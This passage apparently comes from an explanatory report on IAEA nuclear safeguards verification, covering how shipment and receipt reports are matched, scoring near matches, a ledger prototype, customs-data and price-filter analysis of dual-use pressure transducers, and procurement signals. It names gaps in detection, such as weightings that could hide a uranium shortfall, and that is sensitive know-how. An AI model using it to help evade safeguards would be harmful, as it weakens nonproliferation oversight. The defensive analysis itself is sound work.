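When a report arrives in Vienna, the Agency first checks that the entries are valid and complete. For each shipment, the software then searches for a matching receipt from the country named as the destination. If it finds one, it marks the shipment as matched. Otherwise, the shipment stays open and the software keeps searching as new reports come in.

In Arland's case, the two entries might look like this.

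| Field | Arland's shipment | Bessia's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Sent from | Arland, area AF-1 | Arland |
| Sent to | Bessia | Bessia, area BF-2 |
| Date of change | 12 May | 20 June |
| Batch name | AR-77 | UF-14 |
| Number of items | 6 cylinders | 6 cylinders |
| Uranium | 9,000 kg | 9,000 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 360 kg | 360 kg |

A person would probably recognise these as the same shipment, but the software Nardi described would reject the pair because it required identical batch names. The Agency had set strict criteria because there were too many records for anyone to review every match the computer proposed, so wrong matches had to be very unlikely.

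When the software fails to match a transfer, analysts compare the remaining fields by hand. Twice a year, within three months of 30 June and 31 December, the IAEA sends each state a statement of its unmatched transfers. The statement covers the state's own shipments and domestic receipts, as well as receipts that other countries say came from it. Each entry repeats the reported data, including the batch name, weights and line number, so that officials can find the original entry. A state that disagrees should tell the IAEA within 30 days.

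The second document is the quarterly import communication, which goes to the receiving state and lists shipments that other countries have reported sending there. Bessia might learn from it that the IAEA is still waiting for a receipt of batch AR-77. This is efficient, but it gives the receiving state figures it could copy, as a request to confirm an equipment import does. A receipt that Bessia filed before seeing the communication is therefore better evidence than one filed afterwards.

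If an entry turns out to be wrong, the state sends a correction that cites the report and line number of the original. The IAEA can also ask the state to clarify an accounting report, and the state has 30 days to reply.

### How much the software leaves to analysts

The best-known statistics on transit matching come from a workshop held at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in February 2016. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA was then receiving reports of about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were domestic or foreign transfers. The IAEA's software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) repeats the two percentages, citing a 2017 study. These rates are about ten years old, and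 the IAEA may have improved on them since.

Gilligan and colleagues did not say how many of the 500,000 transfers were foreign, and the workload depends heavily on that number. The table below applies their percentages to three assumed values.

| Foreign transfers (assumed) | Foreign transfers left for analysts | Domestic transfers left for analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
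| 50,000 | 37,500 | 22,500 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 20,000 | 95,000 |

In the middle row, foreign transfers are a tenth of the total but make up nearly two-thirds of the work. If an analyst needed five minutes for each of the 60,000 cases, the job would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. Many cases would take far longer, because they require letters to two governments. Raising the match rate for foreign transfers from 25% to 50% would save 12,500 cases. (If the 500,000 figure counts each shipment and its receipt separately, all these numbers should be halved.)

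The 1986 article gives actual counts for foreign shipments, as they stood at the end of May that year.

| Year of shipment | Shipment records | Matched by software | Matched by analysts | Still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |

The software matched 27% of the records for 1984 and 26% of those for 1985. Thirty years later the rate was still about 25%, although computers had improved greatly. This suggests that the data states sent caused the low match rate.

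The table also shows that when software fails to match a shipment with a receipt, this is very weak evidence of missing material. Analysts eventually paired nearly all the shipments that the software could not, leaving 725 of about 60,000 records open for the first three years. More records were open for 1985, mainly because many receipts were not yet due or had not arrived. Nardi added that the records still open from before the last quarter of 1985 involved much less than a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

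Domestic transfers are easier to match because the same state authority receives both reports and can compare them before sending anything to the IAEA. Both plants are also likely to use the same software and material codes. A domestic entry names the exact area receiving the material, whereas an exporter in the 1980s had to name only the country.

### Why correct records fail to match

Differing batch names cause much of the trouble in matching records. Bessia's fuel plant may never have learned that Arland called the batch AR-77, or it may need a name that fits its own stock system. Gilligan and colleagues advise shippers to pass the name on and receivers to use it in their reports. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) report in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* that receivers have followed this advice with varying success. They suggest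 that states also report the number on each uranium cylinder, which the rules did not require. The number is marked on the metal, so both plants can report the same one whatever the receiver calls the batch. A serial number could serve the same purpose for an AI chip.

Splitting a batch makes matching harder still. Arland may report its six cylinders as one batch, while Bessia, which measures each cylinder separately, reports six. No single receipt then equals the 9,000 kg that Arland shipped. A plant may also do the reverse and combine several small deliveries into one batch. Software can look for groups of entries that add up to the right total, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. If Arland has ten open shipments to Bessia, a single receipt could be compared with 1,023 combinations of them, and some may add up correctly by chance.

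Mismatches can also arise when the receiver weighs the material. Suppose Bessia weighs the uranium and finds 8,990 kg. The rules require it to report a receipt of 9,000 kg, the shipper's figure, and to enter the missing 10 kg separately as a shipper/receiver difference, dated the day it established the difference. An operator who has just weighed the material may instead enter 8,990 kg as the receipt, which is more accurate but harder to match with the shipper's report.

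Under this rule, two matching entries of 9,000 kg both contain Arland's measurement, so the match does not confirm how much Bessia received. Bessia's measurement appears only in the separate entry. An analyst checking whether uranium went missing on the way should therefore look at the differences between the two countries' measurements. A shortfall of 10 kg in one shipment could be ordinary measurement error. If 20 shipments in a row arrive 10 kg short, a scale is probably wrong or someone is removing uranium. Differences of exactly zero every time might mean that Bessia does not weigh what it receives.

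Location codes can be out of date or wrong. At the Oak Ridge workshop, officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA discussed cases about an imaginary country, Neptune. In one case, Neptune reports an export, and the IAEA replies that the code for the foreign recipient belongs to a decommissioned facility. An operator may have copied the code from an old form. Neptune's authority would need to check the delivery papers, ask the other country which site received the material, and correct the entry. Until it does, the IAEA cannot rule out that the material went to the decommissioned facility.

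A wrong country code is worse, because the software then searches the wrong country's reports. Nardi gives the example of a state that ships material to country B but enters the code for country X. Country B reports the receipt correctly but under a new batch name. The two reports then disagree on both the destination and the batch name, so the shipment stays unmatched until someone notices the mistake.

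In another of the Oak Ridge cases, Neptune reports an export, and two weeks later the ship returns with mechanical trouble without delivering its cargo. The report was true when Neptune sent it, but no receipt will follow, so Neptune has to correct the export entry to return the material to its own inventory. If it records the returning cargo as an import instead, the IAEA will have an unmatched shipment and an unmatched receipt for uranium that never reached another country. Neptune should also have told the IAEA about the delay. If the circumstances suggest a possible loss of material, the IAEA model requires a special report immediately.

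Voluntary reporting produces mismatches that nobody has a duty to resolve. One nuclear-weapon state may report shipping material to another that does not report receiving it. Even when both report, they may leave out fields that states with comprehensive agreements must fill in, and analysts then have to compare the entries by hand. A missing receipt report from a nuclear-weapon state is therefore weak evidence of where the material went. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that these states agree in advance which transfers both will report, and that they revise the thresholds in INFCIRC/207.

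Late reports increase the number of open entries, but usually only temporarily. Missing reports are more serious. Nardi listed missing reports and inconsistent or incomplete information as the two main reasons why even analysts could not match some shipments. The Oak Ridge workshop concluded that inaccurate reporting was delaying the work more than late reporting. But its participants came from some of the largest and most experienced authorities, and late or missing reports may matter more in countries with small offices.

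### How states could improve the match rate

Most of the workshop's recommendations are inexpensive. An authority should train the people who write its reports and use one set of material codes throughout the country. It should also have a permanent email address for transit matching, so that queries do not go to someone who has left. The IAEA could tell states which field caused each failed match. The participants also suggested publishing statistics on unmatched transfers by country in the Agency's annual safeguards report, hoping the attention would persuade governments to resolve them. Some transfers had remained unmatched for years or even decades, and the papers became harder to find as time passed.

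The IAEA has wanted authorities to contact each other directly since the 1980s, when it began circulating a list of whom to call in each country. Gilligan and colleagues go further, proposing bilateral agreements under which states would notify each other of shipments and confirm receipts promptly. This would help with batch names and wrong codes, but it would also make the two reports less independent, because officials who settle their differences before reporting to the IAEA will send entries that agree.

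The two authorities can safely agree on a batch name in most cases, because it is only a label. But if they agree on a weight without measuring it, a shortage could disappear from the records before the IAEA sees it. A sensible agreement would let the authorities share names, codes and dates while each plant kept its own measurements, and would require the receiver to report any difference.

### Scoring a near match

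The Agency's software, as Nardi described it, either accepted a pair or left it to an analyst. In 2019 a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Washington state, built a prototype that also measures how close two entries are. Frazar and colleagues first require a shipment and a receipt to agree on certain fields, including the batch name, the element and the material balance areas. The software then scores the pair, starting from 1 for a complete match and subtracting penalties for differences in mass, time and number of items, to a minimum of 0.

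The mass and time penalties each have a tolerance, so that small differences cost nothing. For time, the team initially set this at 60 days between shipment and receipt. Each penalty also has a weight that reflects its importance, which users can adjust. The following formula uses invented weights to show how such a score behaves:

score = 1 − 0.5 × M − 0.2 × T − 0.3 × I

M is the difference in mass as a fraction of the shipment, less a tolerance of 0.002. T is the number of days beyond 60, divided by 60. I is the difference in the number of items, as a fraction of the number shipped. None of the three can be less than zero. Pairs that score at least 0.9 count as matched, and lower-scoring pairs count as partial matches.

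Suppose Arland ships 10,000 kg of uranium in five cylinders, and consider two possible receipts.

| | Receipt A | Receipt B |
|---|---|---|
| What Bessia reports | 9,985 kg in 5 cylinders after 56 days | 8,000 kg in 4 cylinders after 75 days |
| Mass (M) | 0.15% short, within tolerance: 0 | 20% short: 0.198 |
| Time (T) | Within 60 days: 0 | 15 days over: 0.25 |
| Items (I) | None missing: 0 | One of five missing: 0.2 |
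| Total penalty | 0 | 0.099 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.209 |
| Score | 1 | 0.791 |
| Result | Matched | Partial match |

Receipt A passes on its score despite a small weighing difference that would fail a rule requiring equal weights. Receipt B goes to an analyst. The separate penalties, which the prototype stores with the record, are more useful here than the total. One cylinder and 2,000 kg are missing, and each cylinder held about 2,000 kg, so the fifth may have travelled on a later ship or gone to another plant. If a second receipt is found for it, the IAEA can add a clarification record for the extra 2,000 kg, and the software will compare the entries again.

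A poor choice of weights could hide a large shortfall in uranium. Suppose Bessia reports 8,000 kg in all five cylinders after 56 days. The pair loses points only for mass, so it scores 0.901 and counts as matched. This should worry an inspector more than receipt B, because a fifth of the uranium is missing even though every container arrived. With a threshold of 0.95, the pair would not count as matched.

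Percentages are also a poor guide for the most sensitive material. If a shipment of 400 kg of plutonium arrives 8 kg short, the shortfall is only 2% and the score is 0.991, but 8 kg is the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. The obvious remedy is to set an absolute limit for each kind of material and send any larger difference to an analyst, whatever the score. The prototype's tolerances are adjustable and could be made stricter, but someone would have to set them with diversion in mind.

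A bigger problem is that the software checks the required fields first and never scores a receipt with a different batch name. Arland's AR-77 and Bessia's UF-14 would therefore still not match. Since renamed batches are a major cause of failure, scoring in this form might do little to raise the 25% rate. Lowering the score for a different batch name instead of excluding the pair would help more, as would using cylinder numbers if the software could do so. However, looser criteria would produce more false matches, and analysts would have to check a sample of the matches.

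### What the distributed ledger added

Frazar and colleagues built their prototype on a distributed ledger, the technology behind blockchains. Several parties share the database, and cryptography links each new record to earlier ones, so altering an old record would leave traces. State authorities post shipments and receipts, and the IAEA can add clarifications. Nobody deletes entries. If a state corrects one, the old version stays visible, but the software stops trying to match it.

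The team expected three benefits. The software would try to match each entry as soon as a state posted it, the score would help inspectors decide what to look at, and everyone could trust the record of what the IAEA had matched and when. Frazar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary workflow software could provide the first two. Much of the gain in speed would come from states reporting continuously instead of monthly, which they could do with a conventional database if they agreed to it.

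The team thinks only the third benefit requires a ledger. Even this is debatable, because the IAEA could digitally sign each record in an ordinary database and give states copies, which would make later changes easy to detect. A ledger would be most useful if governments suspected the IAEA, or each other, of altering old reports. It would not help with a report that was false from the start, because it would preserve the false figure.

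The prototype was also far from practical use. The team tested it on simulated reports and left out cases in which a plant renames or regroups batches after receiving them, so the results do not show how many real transfers it would match. Two users could not work on the same ledger from different computers. Confidentiality was a harder problem. The designers wanted other states to see only when an area had posted an entry and whether that entry had a match. The development software could not search for matches under that restriction, so every state authority needed access to the others' records, including the weights. Frazar and colleagues concluded that this would not be feasible under the present safeguards system, in which states send such details to the IAEA in confidence.

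## Checking declarations against customs and trade statistics

Customs records can sometimes reveal a transfer that neither government reported to the IAEA, because traders have to declare almost everything they send across a border, including dual-use items. Baute and Ardhammar (2018) recount in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* that the IAEA began analysing nuclear trade after the exposure of secret procurement networks in the early 2000s. In 2017 its trade analysts wrote roughly 90 reports for the IAEA groups that evaluate individual states.

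Customs officers classify goods to charge duty and compile statistics, however, so the hard part is working out what a customs record describes.

### From an item to a question

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar, a senior analyst who often starts the day by asking whether a country has traded any goods relevant to safeguards. Analysts regularly monitor some goods, such as reactor parts and the various forms of uranium, and look into others case by case, including mass spectrometers, lasers, pressure transducers and carbon fibre.

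After choosing an item, analysts find its HS code, a product number in the Harmonized System that customs offices use worldwide. They retrieve the trade records under that code and compare them with the state's declarations. They check the types and quantities of goods, the dates and places of the transactions, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and the descriptions of nuclear activities. If an outlier points to an undeclared transfer, the IAEA can write to the state or send inspectors.

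For example, Arland has declared an export to Bessia of about two tonnes of zirconium tubes from Arland's first order. An analyst looks up Arland's customs statistics on zirconium exports to Bessia for the same quarter.

| Customs figure | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 tonnes | The exporter used another code, Arland withheld part of the figure, or the declaration is wrong |
| 2 tonnes | The two sources are consistent, although the customs figure could describe other zirconium goods |
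| 5 tonnes | Arland also sold three tonnes of ordinary zirconium products, or it left some tubes out of its declaration |

The third result is the most common because a customs code nearly always covers more than the controlled item. Versino and Cojazzi (2011), in *Estimation of trade flows related to export-controlled dual-use items*, conclude that trade statistics generally give only an upper bound on trade in controlled goods. A customs figure above the declared one is therefore weak evidence of anything. A lower figure is more informative, because the total for a code should include all trade in the controlled item, but this reasoning fails if the exporter used an unexpected code.

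### Shipment records and national totals

Much of the published work on this method comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, which has helped the IAEA with trade data since 2007. *Understanding nuclear trade* (Versino, Cojazzi and Contini) divides the available customs data into two kinds.

| | Shipment-level records | National totals |
|---|---|---|
| What one record covers | One declaration to customs | All trade between two countries under one code in a month or year |
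| Typical fields | HS code, written description, quantity, value, date, port, names of the parties | Reporting country, partner country, import or export, HS code, period, total value, total quantity |
| Usual source | Private companies that charge a subscription | The United Nations and national statistical offices, often free of charge |

Shipment-level records are much more useful to an investigator. A written description may read "pressure transducer, nickel alloy" where the code indicates only a pressure instrument, and the analyst can look up a named company. But each government decides whether to release such records and which fields to include. Versino and Cojazzi found none for any of the 27 countries then in the European Union, although a slightly earlier map by the same group had shown import records for Spain and Britain. The named buyer may also be a freight agent or a front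 company.

National totals cover far more of the world. Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, had about 150 reporting countries in 2010. But totals don't include company names, individual prices or the number of shipments. If Arland sold Bessia 200 pressure instruments in a year, Comtrade would not show whether one laboratory bought them all or 200 dairies bought one each.

Trade totals also leave out some of the flows likely to include nuclear goods. The European Union and several other countries treat a figure as confidential if it would identify one company or one shipment. Nuclear equipment often has only one or two sellers in a country, so this rule may well hide the flows that matter most. Comtrade omits flows below 1,000 dollars, which is roughly the price of a single controlled pressure transducer.

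A government that wants to hide an import can withhold its trade statistics, and some publish none. The exporting country's statistics may still include the sale. In *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions*, Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues therefore favour using trade data to check imports that a state had no duty to declare. They would look for anomalies in the type of goods, the price or the quantity.

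### Codes that were not written for nuclear control

The World Customs Organization's Harmonized System sorts all goods into about 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code. Each pair of digits narrows the description. Chapter 90 covers optical, measuring and medical instruments, among others. Heading 9026 covers instruments that measure the flow, level or pressure of liquids and gases, and subheading 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure. A tyre gauge and a transducer for a centrifuge plant can both fall under 9026.20.

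Countries share the first six digits of a customs code and may add their own. The European Union uses ten digits, and splits 9026.20 into electronic instruments, gauges with a spiral or metal diaphragm, and other non-electronic instruments. This split does little to identify controlled transducers, because the EU's own guide links them to all three categories.

Conversely, one controlled item may fall under several codes, depending on its material, its state of manufacture or whether the seller regards it as a part or a whole machine. An analyst who searches only the most obvious code can miss a sale that an exporter honestly entered under another.

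Revisions to the product codes add to the confusion, because the World Customs Organization issues a new version about every five years and countries switch at different times. In 2007, governments were reporting trade in five different classifications, according to *Tackling Discrepancies in Trade Data* (Bustos, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). To make the figures comparable, Comtrade converts each code into a single code in the neighbouring version, even when the official tables link it to several. For example, the 2007 code for electronic processors corresponds to four codes from 1992, but Comtrade keeps only one. After repeated conversions, about 500 of the 5,000 products in the 1992 version have disappeared from the data for 2022. A country may therefore seem to have stopped importing a product when only the code has changed.

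Analysts use correspondence tables to match items on a control list to customs codes. Experts compile these tables by comparing the two lists. The main one for Europe is the EU's Correlation Table, which links the EU's dual-use list to customs codes. That list had 2,231 entries in 2011. Germany publishes its own table.

The Joint Research Centre combined these tables in a search tool called The Big Table. It holds the Harmonized System, the main control lists (including Annex II and both Nuclear Suppliers Group lists), and IAEA handbooks that describe how manufacturers make each item and what it looks like. An analyst can type in a word or select an item, read its definition, and see related entries in the other documents.

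Some links are native, meaning an expert made them directly. The software derives others by joining two existing links. For example, experts had matched pressure transducers on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list (item 3.A.7) to the same goods on the EU list (item 2B230), and the Correlation Table matches 2B230 to HS 9026.20, so the software can link 3.A.7 to 9026.20 even though nobody matched the two directly. When a control list changes, someone only has to match the new version to the old one, and the customs codes carry over.

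Derived links save a lot of work, but they also carry over errors from earlier matches. If the first match is only partial, the customs code at the end of the chain may describe a different item. Analysts can attach notes to a link, for instance that customs code 9026.20 is worth searching for instruments priced at around 1,000 dollars. The IAEA's trade analysis unit was using the tool when Versino and colleagues described it.

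### Filtering pressure instruments by price

That note about price comes from the best-known published example of the method. Controlled transducers can measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, but chemical plants and semiconductor factories also use them. At the time they cost around 1,000 dollars each, more than most pressure gauges but less than the most sophisticated instruments.

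Versino and colleagues collected two years of monthly figures on worldwide exports under 9026.20 to one unnamed country. Quantities and values varied widely. They divided the total value in each record by the number of items to get a unit value, and kept only the records with unit values between 800 and 1,200 dollars. For example, they would keep a record of one exporter selling 20 instruments in a month for 19,000 dollars, or 950 dollars each. The unit values in the remaining records matched the market price of controlled transducers, and Versino and colleagues suggested that these records might justify asking what the goods were.

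The filter works best on single shipments or small monthly totals because a unit value is an average. Three hypothetical months show what can go wrong.

| What the exporter sold in the month | Unit value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 controlled transducers at $1,000 | $1,000 | Correct flag |
| 20 controlled transducers at $1,000 and 180 simple gauges at $50 | $145 | Missed |
| 50 simple gauges at $50 and 50 laboratory instruments at $2,000 | $1,025 | False alarm |

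In the third month nobody sold anything for close to 1,000 dollars. National statistics do not include the spread of prices, so an analyst could not tell the first month from the third.

Freight and insurance can also push a record out of the price range. A transducer that leaves Arland at 1,180 dollars may appear in Bessia's import figures at 1,239 dollars once customs officers add 5% for transport and insurance. The range also needs updating, since 1,000 dollars is worth less now than in 2010.

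Since 2005, UN statisticians have handled quantities in a way that leaves fewer of them missing. Gaulier and Zignago (2010) warn in *BACI* that this tends to narrow the spread of unit values, mostly for minor exporters. An analyst filtering for unusual prices should therefore check whether the exporting country actually reported the number of items.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good filter produces many false alarms when the controlled goods are rare. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 shipment records under 9026.20, 20 of which are for controlled transducers. The filter flags 16 of those 20, but it also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980.

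| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled transducers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other instruments | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Although the filter catches 80% of the controlled goods and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest, only 16 of its 65 flags are correct, or about a quarter. If just two of the 1,000 shipments were controlled and the filter performed equally well, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

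The filter is still useful because a flagged shipment has a 25% chance of being a controlled transducer, compared with 2% for a shipment picked at random. The analyst can then apply a second test, such as whether the buyer makes anything that needs such an instrument. If that test keeps 13 of the 16 correct flags and 3 of the 49 false ones, 13 of the remaining 16 flags are correct. However, the two tests together have missed 7 of the 20 controlled shipments.

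Even a correct flag shows only that someone sold a controlled transducer, probably with a licence and probably to a factory. With no export declaration to check the record against, it is more useful to compare it with Bessia's declared nuclear activities. Twenty transducers would be unremarkable in a country with a declared enrichment plant, but worth asking about in a country with no such plant, no chemical industry and no chip factories.

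### Why honest customs figures disagree

So far the analyst has used one country's figures. The exporting and importing countries each publish statistics for the same trade, and economists call the two sets mirror data. Comparing them resembles comparing declarations and has the same four outcomes, but mismatches are far more common.

Bustos and colleagues compared what exporters and importers reported about total trade between every pair of countries in 2010. In about half the pairs, neither country reported any trade. Only the exporter reported trade in 9.3% of pairs, and only the importer in 10%. Both reported it in about 31%, and in nearly two-thirds of those pairs the two values differed by more than 25%. The share with large differences has grown since the 1960s, even as more countries have begun to report.

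The gaps between exporters' and importers' figures are larger for individual products. *Notes on BACI (analytical database of international trade). 1989-2002 version*, an early version of Gaulier and Zignago's work, found that the gap exceeded 100% for half of the observations at the six-digit level. Gaps of that size are too common to be treated as suspicious on their own.

Most of the causes are innocent.

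- **Freight and insurance.** Export values usually exclude these costs and import values usually include them. Arland may record a sale at 100,000 dollars and Bessia at 108,000.
- **Timing.** Goods that leave on 20 December and arrive on 15 January belong to different years.
- **Re-export.** If goods go through a trader in Corvia, Arland may name Corvia as the destination while Bessia names Arland as the origin, and neither entry then has a match.
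- **Confidentiality.** A country may leave a sensitive product out of its detailed figures and include it only in a broader category.
- **Misclassification.** The two customs offices may put the same goods under different codes.

Gaulier and Zignago point out that customs officers generally take more care over the origin of imports, which determines the duty, than over the destination of exports. A safeguards analyst who uses exporters' records to find out where equipment went is therefore relying on the less reliable field.

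Gaps with innocent causes often follow a recognisable pattern. A freight gap stays at roughly the same percentage from year to year, while a timing gap should reverse in the following period. Misclassification may produce a shortage under one code and a surplus of similar size under a related one. For goods that pass through a trading hub, the hub's own statistics may connect the original export to the final import. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group that estimates illicit financial flows, uses Hong Kong's re-export records to adjust the Comtrade figures in this way. A gap that fits none of these patterns is more worth raising with the state.

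### What averaging removes

Economists usually want one figure for each trade flow. BACI, a widely used database from the French research centre CEPII, provides this by reconciling exporters' and importers' reports in the Comtrade data. Its method has two main steps.

First, Gaulier and Zignago estimate freight and insurance and subtract them from the import values. They have no direct record of these costs for each product, so they use a regression on the distance between the two countries, whether they share a border, whether either is landlocked, the year and the product's typical unit value. Goods that are cheap for their weight, for instance, generally cost more to ship relative to their price.

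Second, they estimate how reliable each country's reports are. For each flow they take the absolute value of ln(exporter's figure ÷ importer's figure), which is zero when the two figures agree and grows as they diverge. They then use a statistical analysis to separate each country's effect on this gap from the effects of its trading partners and products, so that a careful country does not get a poor score for trading with careless ones. The final value is an average of the two reports, weighted toward the more reliable country's.

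Combining two countries' trade reports into one value can remove the evidence an investigator needs. Suppose Arland reports exporting 1,000,000 dollars of zirconium to Bessia, and Bessia reports importing 210,000 dollars. Removing a 5% freight markup brings Bessia's figure to 200,000. If the database gives Arland's report a weight of 0.7 and Bessia's 0.3, the reconciled value is 0.7 × 1,000,000 + 0.3 × 200,000, or 760,000 dollars. Neither country reported that figure, and it hides the 800,000-dollar gap between them. If Bessia had reported nothing, the database would have used Arland's figure alone, and the flow would have looked the same as one that both countries had confirmed.

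Analysts should therefore look for mismatches in the original reports. The reliability estimates could still help them, because a large gap is more surprising between two countries whose figures usually match their partners' than between two that report carelessly.

### The Nuclear Trade Atlas

Reconciled data are better suited to a broad picture of who trades what. The Joint Research Centre and two US national laboratories used BACI for this purpose in a book and online tool, which Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, describe. To choose the customs codes, they estimated the chance that trade under each one is relevant to nuclear activities:

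P(nuclear | HS) = P(nuclear | NSG) × P(NSG | HS)

Here NSG stands for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists. The last term is the share of trade under the code that meets the group's specification for an item. The term before it is the share of those qualifying items that go to nuclear uses. If one in ten instruments under a code met the specification and one in five of those went to nuclear plants, the result would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

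Trade control experts estimated one term and nuclear specialists estimated the other, both only to an order of magnitude. The formula also leaves out uncontrolled goods that end up in nuclear plants, such as ordinary pumps. It is reasonable for ranking codes, but too rough to give the probability for a particular shipment.

Only 17 commodities survived the selection.

| Relevance of the HS codes | Commodities |
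|---|---|
| Highest | Uranium ores and concentrates; natural uranium; enriched uranium and plutonium; nuclear reactors and parts; unused fuel elements |
| High | Thorium ores and concentrates; heavy water; beryllium |
| Medium | Depleted uranium and thorium; zirconium; machinery for separating isotopes |
| Low | Radioactive elements and isotopes; irradiated fuel elements; nickel powder; tungsten articles; tantalum articles; high-purity magnesium |

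Some ratings look odd. Irradiated fuel, for example, is clearly nuclear but has a low rating, presumably because traders enter other goods under the same code. The Atlas doesn't include pressure transducers, which suggests how little of the dual-use trade such a map can cover.

For each country the Atlas also gives an index of revealed comparative advantage, which compares a commodity's share of the country's trade with its share of world trade:

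RCA = (country's trade in the commodity ÷ country's total trade) ÷ (world trade in the commodity ÷ total world trade)

A value above 1 means the country trades more of the commodity than its size would suggest. A high value for exports usually indicates a competitive industry, and a high value for imports may indicate heavy use of the product or dependence on foreign suppliers.

The index depends heavily on the size of the economy. Suppose zirconium makes up 0.005% of world trade. If Bessia imports $1 billion of goods a year, including $200,000 of zirconium, zirconium's share is 0.02% and the index is 4. The same purchase by a country that imports $500 billion of goods gives an index of 0.008. A small country can therefore look like a major user after one order, and a large country could hide many such orders in its ordinary trade.

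The Joint Research Centre published a new edition of the *Nuclear Trade Atlas* on 7 May 2026. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the codes also include non-nuclear items, but consider them a good large-scale view of potentially nuclear trade. This edition also uses BACI, so it has the same drawback for anyone looking for mismatches. The data are available in *Nuclear Trade Atlas Data 2020-2024*. According to the Joint Research Centre, the release for 2016 to 2020 contained 95,332 records, each with two countries, a year, a code, a value and a weight, but no company name.

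### What the IAEA does with the results

These statistics are most useful for judging what a country's industry can do. Versino, Marinova and colleagues (2018) tested the comparative advantage index for this purpose in *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities*. For example, a country that exports large amounts of zirconium products probably has the skills to make fuel tubes, whether or not it has declared making them. The IAEA carries out such assessments for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

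Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* that the assessments help determine the IAEA's estimate of how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon, which influences how often and how intensively inspectors work there. A trade figure can therefore affect inspections even if it never leads to a question about a particular sale.

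### Machine learning on trade records

Researchers have begun to look for patterns that an analyst might miss. In *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, Lee, Lim and Yim (2026) used machine learning on international trade data to predict the risk of nuclear proliferation. They found that trade data could help, and that the most important trade code was one for signalling explosives, followed by codes for inorganic bases and certain pumps. But countries buy these goods for many reasons. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a model has few cases to learn from and may pick up coincidences. A prediction about a country also doesn't identify a specific shipment for the analyst to ask about.

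The coding problem affects this research too. Lee and colleagues list HS 8401.20 among the important codes and describe it as reactors and their parts. In the Atlas, that code covers machinery for separating isotopes, and importing such machinery would be much more telling.

Other methods start from individual records. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a pilot project in which NTI and the research group C4ADS trained a model on the shipments of companies with no known link to nuclear weapons, then used it to flag unusual shipments by others. Experts screened the flags, and Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* reported that their work led the US Commerce Department to add four organisations to its list. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty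 that protects the ozone layer. It sorts 100,000 trade records by value and weight and picks out rare, very large trades. This method would work less well against a buyer who keeps orders to ordinary amounts.

The IAEA is interested in such tools. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists awareness of nuclear trade among the abilities for which the Agency wants outside support, although not among its 17 top priorities. It also describes two wider projects, to use AI in verification and to bring the Agency's scattered data onto one platform. *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, the IAEA's report on a January 2025 meeting, notes that AI already helps staff find and rank open-source information, but concludes that it cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. Better models may change how much of the analysis people need to do, but governments would probably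 still want a person to take responsibility for an accusation.

The shared data platform may be more useful than a better model for checking declarations. Outside researchers can flag a suspicious shipment, but states file their declarations in confidence, so only the IAEA can check whether the exporter or the importer reported it.

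## Using supplier enquiries, export denials and intelligence

Customs statistics cover only goods that cross a border. If a company in Arland turns down an order from Bessia, there is no export to declare and no customs record to search. But the buyer has already described in writing what it wants, and that description can reveal more than a customs code would.

Tarvainen (2009) explains in *Unfair Trade* that the IAEA takes an interest in failed purchases because a government with a secret nuclear programme still has to buy sensitive items on the open market, and its attempts leave traces with the sellers. Janssens and colleagues point out that signs of procurement for a hidden enrichment plant may emerge long before anyone installs the equipment, whereas an export declaration can reach the IAEA five months after shipment.

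The further an order gets, the more people have a record of it.

| How far the order got | Who has a record | How the IAEA might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| The seller refused or ignored the enquiry | The seller | The seller tells its government, which tells the IAEA |
| The seller applied for a licence and the government refused | The seller, its government and any governments it notified | One of those governments volunteers the refusal |
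| Customs officers seized the goods | The government that seized them | That government reports the seizure |
| The buyer received the goods | Both companies, customs and perhaps a licensing office | Trade data, or a declaration if the item is on Annex II |

### From the sales desk to the IAEA

Suppose a trading company in Corvia emails an Arland firm in March to ask for 60 pressure transducers, which it says are for a dairy in Bessia. The sales assistant notices that the buyer wants sensors made of a nickel alloy that resists uranium hexafluoride, which a dairy would not need. The buyer also offers to pay in advance and gives a freight agent's address for delivery. The buyer stops replying when the assistant asks for the dairy's name.

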